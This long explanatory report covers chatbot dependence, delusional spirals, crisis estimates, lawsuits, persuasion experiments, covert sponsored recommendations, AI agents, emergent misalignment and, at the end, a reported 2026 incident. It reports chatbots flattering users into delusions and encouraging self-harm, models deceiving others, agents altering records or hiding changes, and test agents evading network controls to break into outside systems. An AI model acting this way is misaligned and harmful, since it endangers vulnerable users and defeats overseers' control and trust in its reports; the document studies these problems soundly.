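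The study cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, and set up the language model that extracted quotations to prioritize dependence. They used the same model to estimate which writers were aged 13 to 17 from clues such as mentions of parents and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts it selected were correct, and it missed about a quarter of those it should have selected. The researchers could not verify anyone's age.

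The dependence described in such posts is also not a diagnosis. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that the available evidence does not establish such dependence as a clinical disorder. A teenager who gives up sleep and schoolwork for a chatbot may need help even without a diagnosis.

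### How a long conversation reinforces a belief

A user who isn't attached to a chatbot can still come to harm in a long conversation, because a language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits. If u stands for a user's message and r for a reply, the model chooses its third reply according to

P(r₃ | u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃)

This is the probability of each possible reply, given everything to the right of the bar. That includes the model's own earlier replies, r₁ and r₂, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later replies.

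Suppose an accountant who has slept badly for weeks notices that three cars on his street have number plates ending in 7. He asks a chatbot whether this is a coincidence. It compliments him on his eye for detail and calls the plates an intriguing pattern. The chatbot makes no claim about what the cars are doing there, but he and the chatbot are now discussing the three numbers as a pattern.

He asks what the pattern could mean. The chatbot's reply fits the conversation by listing possible meanings, including that somebody is watching the street. He picks that one and mentions that he left his last job on bad terms. The next reply connects the two and suggests he keep a record of the cars. The record fills quickly, because about one plate in ten ends in 7. When his sister says she is worried about him, he tells the chatbot, which now has pages of apparent evidence in its input. It answers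 that people who haven't seen the record may find it hard to understand.

A tester who read any one of these replies alone might think it accepts the accountant's suspicion a little too easily but is hardly dangerous. The chatbot's tendency to agree with users, which preference training can strengthen, makes each step more likely. The accountant also contributes by following up on the replies that interest him and ignoring the rest. If the chatbot keeps a memory of past conversations, his suspicion may reappear in a new one.

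He also makes a mistake about evidence. Suppose he first thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that someone is watching him. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right, so he doubles the odds each time it agrees.

| Times the chatbot has agreed | Odds that he is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
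| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

If the model would have agreed whether he was right or wrong, its agreement is not evidence, and he should have stayed at 10%. Even a chatbot that agreed more often when he was right would not give him five independent opinions, since each reply depends on the ones before it. Real people don't calculate like this, but anyone who counts repeated agreement as new confirmation makes the same kind of error.

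A despairing thought can grow in a similar way. When a woman writes that she is a burden to her family, a good reply acknowledges how painful that feels without accepting that it is true. A reply that accepts it, however gently, can leave her more convinced of it when she writes her next message.

Developers train models to respond carefully to such messages, but the training can weaken as a conversation continues. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the company has begun keeping short, temporary notes about serious warning signs so that the model can take account of them in later conversations.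 OpenAI reports large improvements on its own tests, but these imitate high-risk conversations, so they can't show how many real users the change has helped.

### Transcripts and case reports

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought. Journalists often write of "AI psychosis", but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because that term names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

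The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a language model check every message for them. They also labelled 560 messages themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, slightly below their agreement with one another (0.61).

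More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbots presented themselves as sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship, and these expressions often occurred close to the chatbots' claims of sentience. The expressions of romantic interest or friendship may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to express such feelings and encourage the chatbot to do the same.

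The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots often acknowledged the users' feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

All 19 users had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that contained no sign of delusions, so the results cannot show how often conversations go badly. Without logs from contented users, it's also hard to know how unusual the sycophancy was. Chatbots may flatter users almost as often in ordinary conversations, such as one about plans for a garden.

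Clinicians can add what transcripts leave out, such as drug use and earlier illness. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Chatbot use appears in such notes only if the patient mentions it and the psychiatrist thinks it worth recording.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chat excerpts they read suggest that a chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They attribute the episode to substance use, but the chatbot may have made it worse or harder to treat.

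*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. Six weeks after he began antipsychotic medication, he had improved little. He had gone from a few hours of games and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI. He already had the delusions when doctors first saw him, before they recorded this change.

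Reviews can make this evidence look more extensive than it is. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual. In the seventh, researchers simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts and found that models were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* covers 35 studies, but these include a 2005 experiment on long-term relationships with computers and a 2018 study of a wellness app, both from well before ChatGPT.

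### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble. It doesn't give the total number of users, but Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts it at more than 800 million a week, which allows a rough calculation of how many people each percentage represents.

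| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one person can show more than one sign. The numbers also depend heavily on the detection system's accuracy, because the signs are rare. Suppose 400,000 users really express suicidal intent in a week. If the system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it flags 320,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake. The total, about 1.12 million, would be close to the estimate in the table, even though most of those people had not expressed suicidal intent.

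The estimates can also miss people, because many people in crisis never say so explicitly. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Even the clinicians who helped the company assess replies to such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

These are signs of distress among users, and most may be unrelated to ChatGPT. In U.S. government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously thought about suicide in the past year. A product with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from many such people whatever it does. The estimates show that a poor reply could matter in a great many ChatGPT conversations.

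### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Several families have asked courts to hold chatbot companies responsible. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. They alleged that its product had drawn him into a harmful relationship with a chatbot character. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this relationship as months of immersive romantic interaction. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and the allegations remain unproven.

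The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. That count does not distinguish harmful replies from those that urged him to get help. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Both counts could be correct if ChatGPT gave good replies at some points and harmful ones at others.

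Also in November 2025, two advocacy groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had contributed to delusions or other psychological harm. At the start of 2026, OpenAI was contesting the claims against it, and no court had decided whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

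To win in court, a family generally has to show that a company's conduct contributed to the death. Chat logs are unusually detailed evidence of what a person read in their last months, but a court cannot tell from them what the person would have done without a chatbot.

### Whether chatbots cause distress or attract it

People who are lonely, depressed or becoming ill may turn to chatbots because of their distress, in which case heavy use is a sign of the problem rather than its cause. The clinical cases partly support this, since one man had taken a substance that can cause psychosis and the other already had delusions. Delusions also tend to include the technology of their time. In 1919, a psychiatrist described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

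Some cases must be coincidences. Roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would develop one in a year, or nearly 4,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mind. Many of them would have been talking to it when they fell ill, and some of the transcripts would be alarming.

But a person's vulnerability doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, just as a weak heart doesn't rule out a drug as the cause of a death. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose what they call a provisional mechanism, in which existing vulnerabilities and heavy use combine with a model's sycophancy and false statements. A chatbot's constant availability may add to the risk if it keeps someone awake, because lack of sleep is a risk factor for psychosis.

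Pang and colleagues reached a similar view after interviewing 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. They concluded that a chatbot intensifies the emotional state a user brings to it, which would help to explain why some people regain confidence with a companion and others become more dependent. Good effects should be counted too. In one study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. That is their own judgement, and nobody can know what would have happened without the app, but the same is true of many accounts of harm.

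The evidence for causation is strongest for the pain of losing a companion chatbot, because expressions of distress rose immediately after companies changed their products. The evidence is much weaker for delusions. Transcripts show chatbots endorsing delusional beliefs, and it is reasonable to think this makes some people worse, but no study has measured how many would have become equally ill without chatbots.

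OpenAI and its competitors could find out more than outside researchers can. A company that develops a better safeguard for long conversations could introduce it to randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart, then compare how often signs of delusion or suicidal intent persist or worsen in each group. If vulnerable people merely bring their distress to the chatbot, these rates should be similar across groups. The staggered release would delay a possible protection for some users, which would be hard to justify if the company already had good reason to think the safeguard worked.

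## Whether a pleasant chatbot is more persuasive

Someone who feels at ease with a chatbot might check its statements less carefully. Neuroscience News, summarizing Roberts's paper on make-believe, states as fact that a chatbot's charming manner "lowers the user's critical guard", but Roberts did not test this. Researchers who have tested parts of the idea found that, in one-off conversations about politics, the number of facts a chatbot gives matters more than its friendliness.

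A conversation can change a person's mind in several ways. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to replace her gas boiler with a heat pump. A chatbot might persuade her with information, by comparing running costs and telling her about a grant. It might persuade her through trust or rapport, if she follows its recommendation because it has been kind to her about other things. Or it might persuade her through repeated exposure, if it brings up heat pumps every week until buying one seems obvious. These ways overlap, because a chatbot she talks to every week also has more chances to inform her and win her trust.

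### Political opinions and the number of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

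Across the versions tested, the conversation raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone could have moved from 45 to about 54, or a few people could have changed their minds completely while most didn't move. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

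The researchers gave the models eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judging and asks about the other person's experiences, did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. It is probably the closest of the eight to building rapport, so its poor result counts against the idea that warmth is what persuades people.

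The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the versions tested, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for release. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. But the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so something else about fact-filled replies, such as how confident they sound, may also have contributed.

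As persuasion rose, accuracy tended to fall. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% when it had other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

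The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may simply make more mistakes.

Personalisation also had little effect on persuasion. Some models were given the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also given details such as age and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

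### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to persuade, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

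| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
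| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

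This slower AI seemed more human to participants, by 7.5 points out of 100, but persuaded them less. They rated its arguments about 12 points weaker, felt 6.8 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation 6.4 points less. The limit therefore reduced rapport as well as information, and either could explain some of the lost persuasion. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

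In the last experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Others talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

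Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so rapport might explain part of its success. But they may just as well have rated it highly on everything because it had convinced them. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or facial expressions.

Information may also matter less for actions than for opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that a conversation's effects on attitudes and behaviour need not go together, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act.

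These effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, people who had talked with the AI about Save the Children did not give a detectably larger share of a new £1 bonus than the others.

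### Experiments that vary warmth directly

The political experiments varied strategy and speed, but warmth only indirectly. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) deliberately varied warmth in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 British adults to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then talked with a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

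Everyone received the same counterarguments. In the warm version, the chatbot added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". In the tailored version, it explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Some participants had a chatbot that was both warm and tailored, and some had one that was neither.

The plain chatbot reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone made the chatbot about 7 points out of 100 less persuasive, but a chatbot with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The choice of chatbot made no detectable difference to people's decisions. With every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds.

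The researchers suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis made the chatbot seem less competent. Both effects were too small to detect reliably with the study's number of participants, so they may not hold up. Participants rated the plain chatbot's warmth slightly above the middle of the scale, so the experiment tested only the effect of extra cheerfulness. A kind chatbot might still persuade more people than a rude one.

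Other studies of warmth have had mixed results. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to look things up, reviews several, including work in which people saw a warmer chatbot as less risky but were no more willing to accept chatbots. If that is right, a friendly manner can make a chatbot seem more harmless without making it more influential. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also reports no significant effect of emotional content on persuasion.

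Flattery may persuade people more than general friendliness does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations in which a chatbot tried to change people's answers to reasoning questions, and found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so the chatbot may have praised people who were already starting to accept its answer. In the earlier experiments on quarrels, approval also affected people's judgement, but a warm tone made no detectable difference.

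### Trust after repeated conversations

Most persuasion experiments use a chatbot the participant has never talked to. Jones and colleagues instead gave people five conversations with the same one. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. It always argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others.

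When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unhelpful chatbot 48% of the time, no less often than the helpful one (38%). People relied heavily on the chatbot from the start and became more cautious only when they saw that it was wrong. They also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% vs. 65%).

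These questions had definite answers, and the participants in the first experiment were psychology students. Personal and political advice can rarely be checked against a known answer, so a user may not find out for months whether it was good, or may never find out. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports the more reassuring result that people followed a deceptive model less as the questions went on but followed a truthful one as much as before.

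Regular use can make a chatbot seem better even when it doesn't learn anything about the user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had information from a questionnaire, and a third had neither. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. The study did not measure whether people became easier to persuade on other subjects.

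In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked with a warm chatbot scored 2.7 points higher on a 100-point measure of reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice, than people who talked with a cool one. Discussing personal problems instead of politics made a larger difference of 8.6 points, which grew over the month. The topic may therefore matter more than the chatbot's warmth, although someone who discusses a divorce also has more advice to act on than someone who debates transport policy.

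After a month, users of warm chatbots were also about 5 points more inclined than users of cool ones to believe that AI is actually conscious, though nobody had set out to change this belief. A single conversation had no such effect, so this is some of the clearest evidence that repeated exposure is a separate route to changing beliefs. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether a friendly chatbot can use repeated conversations to win an argument.

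People can find an argument convincing without trusting its source. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that people's beliefs about which country a model came from did not affect how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise cite research in which labeling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.

### Advertising inside a chatbot

A chatbot that recommends products may have a reason to favour some of them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked with a chatbot. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias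 and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
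| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. By chance alone, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book.

A chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally did not lead significantly more people to choose them than the search page did, even though people enjoyed using the chatbot more. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. Labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which could have been chance.

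The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, so the researchers could not tell how much the praise helped. The strongest predictor of someone choosing a sponsored book was the chatbot pointing out drawbacks in the others or describing them flatly. For example, it might call one thriller gripping and describe its rival, in a friendly tone, as a bit slow for some readers. Personalising the recommendations also helped, unlike in the political experiments, perhaps because taste matters more in choosing a novel than in judging a tax.

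Participants did not seem to regret their choices much. Those the chatbot had persuaded were as willing as the rest to keep the book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Choosing a free e-book is a small decision, however, and people might look harder for bias when choosing a pension. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser could pay to reach the readers most likely to be interested.

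### Reducing belief in conspiracy theories

The same abilities can help people correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A language model responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

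A believer may know dozens of details about a conspiracy theory, and a friend may be unable to answer them, but a language model can respond to each one immediately. This fits the political experiments, in which information was important. Yazan and colleagues point out that all the persuasive conversations in the study were personalised, so it could not measure how much tailoring adds to a factual answer. In later research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, Costello and his colleagues found that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so conversation does not by itself favour the truth.

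### Paid participants and ordinary users

Participants in these experiments are paid, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour reading dozens of claims about rail fares. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. A real campaign would have to get people to start such a conversation and keep reading, which could limit its influence much more than any weakness in its arguments.

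Payment does not fully explain why participants in the 2025 experiments kept talking, since they could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee but continued for an average of seven. Opinion changes that last for months are also unlikely to come only from people giving the answer they think the researchers want. Many users already ask chatbots for advice, so a company that wanted to influence them would already have their attention.

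In the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who think carefully respond mainly to arguments, while people who don't are more affected by cues such as whether they like the speaker. Paid participants who have just read a political statement and know they must rate it again are probably thinking fairly carefully. If so, the experiments may underestimate how much a chatbot's warmth would persuade a tired person chatting before bed.

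The participants in the political and shopping experiments also had no history with the chatbot. A man who has confided in the same chatbot for a year may give its opinion on vaccines more weight than a stranger's. The best test of whether comfort lowers people's guard would be to randomly assign people to a warm or a cool chatbot for several months, then have both versions make the same case for the same false claim.

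### What a user can notice

A user can easily notice praise, a "Sponsored" label or a chatbot that keeps returning to one product. In the book experiment, only 22% of people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were often right, as about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. A warning may help people look for such signs. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection.

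In the comparison with human experts, people were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

People may not be able to judge whether a chatbot has influenced them from how much they like it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked with one chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgements and another that did not. They rated the two about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that, and a study this small could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

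People cannot detect some kinds of influence from the conversation alone. The woman with the old boiler could check the running costs a chatbot gave her against her own bills, and ask an installer about the grant. But she could not tell from a polite and accurate answer that the chatbot had left out a cheaper model, or that the company behind it had instructed it to do so.

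## What a friendly conversation shows about a system that can act

In the persuasion experiments, the chatbot could recommend a novel or a donation, but it was always the participant who chose the book or gave the money. An agent can do these things itself. Someone who has asked a chatbot for a hundred recipes may now let the same product order the ingredients, and he will probably judge the risk by how well the recipes turned out.

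### From text to action

Like ELIZA, a language model produces only text, but developers can connect it to other software. They give the model a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and a fixed format for requesting each one. When the model writes a request, an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model writes a final answer for the user.

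The consequences of a mistake depend on what the developer has connected to the model. If a man asks a chatbot for a recipe and it lists 40 eggs instead of 4, he notices and laughs, but if the model also has access to his supermarket account, it may order 40 eggs. The error could be the same in both cases, and the message confirming the order could be as cheerful as the recipe.

Companies now sell such agents to ordinary customers. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* gives ChatGPT Work as an example, along with Dots, which OpenAI launched for some paying subscribers on September 29, 2026. These products can search a user's files, use connected services and work through long tasks with less supervision than a chatbot needs. An agent connected to someone's cloud storage may read documents they never meant to share.

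A simple request can involve dozens of decisions, so small error rates add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a task takes 50 steps, and any error spoils the result. The chance of a spoiled result is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which lowers that chance, but one early mistake can also cause several later ones.

### What a thousand good conversations can show

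Suppose a woman has had 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and none has gone wrong. If each conversation independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of 1,000 without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

For n conversations, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 1,000 conversations, it gives 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications, and advised using it for series of more than 30 operations.

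A failure rate too low for one person to notice can still affect many people. The table assumes a service with 1.2 billion users who each have one conversation a week.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 conversations all go well | Failures a week among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | 3.6 million |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | 90% | 120,000 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 12,000 |

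Given her record, 3.6 million failed conversations a week is the highest plausible number, and the true number could be far lower. But if the chatbot failed once in 10,000 conversations, 120,000 conversations would fail every week, and nine in ten people with as much experience as hers would still have seen nothing wrong.

Her conversations are also unlikely to be independent, because they come from one person who asks about the same few subjects in much the same way. If 990 of them were about cooking and 10 were about medication, only those 10 count toward the bound for medication, which is 26% by the exact formula. For tasks she has never tried, such as letting the model pay her bills, her record provides no bound.

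The calculation also assumes that she would recognise a failure. People in the persuasion experiments were poor at spotting false claims, and if she notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. She also cannot be sure that conditions have stayed the same, because a company can change the model without changing the chat window, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

Some statisticians object to estimating a failure rate from a record of zero failures as if nothing else were known. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that an estimate should use all available information, and that deliberately cautious upper bounds may backfire when people base later predictions or decisions on them.

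If the woman uses all the information, she can count the developer's tests as well as her own experience. If the developer had run 99,000 conversations of the same kinds without a failure, adding them to her 1,000 would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.003%, though only a hundredth of the evidence would be her own. Other information, such as reports of failures in similar systems, could raise the estimated rate.

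### Harmlessness as a training goal

Developers do train models to avoid harm. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote that a good assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words partly because they were easy to remember, and acknowledged that the criteria were ambiguous and could conflict. For example, helping a user commit fraud would harm somebody else.

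The company then applied preference training to helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers noted as an important limitation that they had essentially focused on the models' average behaviour. A model can do very well on average and still fail badly in rare situations, for example by answering 9,999 requests well and deleting a company's records on the next.

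Researchers still disagree about how far the criteria conflict. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) cites work in which improving a model on one criterion made it worse on another, and other work in which developers improved both together. Neither result settles how a model trained mostly on conversations will behave when it has tools and a difficult task.

Anthropic's tests suggest that a model's behavior depends on the setting. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, and sometimes gave minor help with serious crimes. When told to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly, Opus 4.6 also seemed more willing than earlier models to deceive other participants. Anthropic considered the risk from the models' own actions low but not negligible.

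A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes further test scenarios in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program. Someone who read only the agent's polite final report could miss either. According to the post, Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail, so developers can reduce such behaviour once they find it.

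### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of a narrow task. They generally expect this to change how the model does that task and little else. In several experiments, however, narrow fine-tuning made models behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sets out a strict definition. The bad behaviour must increase because of the fine-tuning, and both the behaviour and the question that prompts it must fall outside the subject of the training. It must also be a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. If a developer fine-tunes a model on dangerous advice about car repairs, a fluent suggestion to steal from a pension fund would count. Dangerous advice about brakes would not, because it is still about car repairs, and neither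 would gibberish about pensions, because it reflects a loss of ability.

The researchers built a benchmark called EMERGE to apply this definition, and used it on eight models that anyone can download and 13 sets of training examples. They compared harmful training with similar but harmless training, and checked whether the models had simply become less capable. They argue that an overall rate of bad answers is not enough, because two models with the same rate may behave badly in different ways.

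In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some unrelated questions badly and others well. They found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted that activity in similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated questions, which may help explain why the effects spread.

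These experiments show why good conversations about one subject cannot guarantee good behaviour on another after further training. Researchers induce the misalignment deliberately, so the results aren't evidence that any popular chatbot has become misaligned. A developer may be able to predict and test for changes in behaviour, but a user usually doesn't know that the training has happened.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

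In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' ability to find security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack either. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and Tom's Guide reports that roughly 700 took part in the test that led to the attack.

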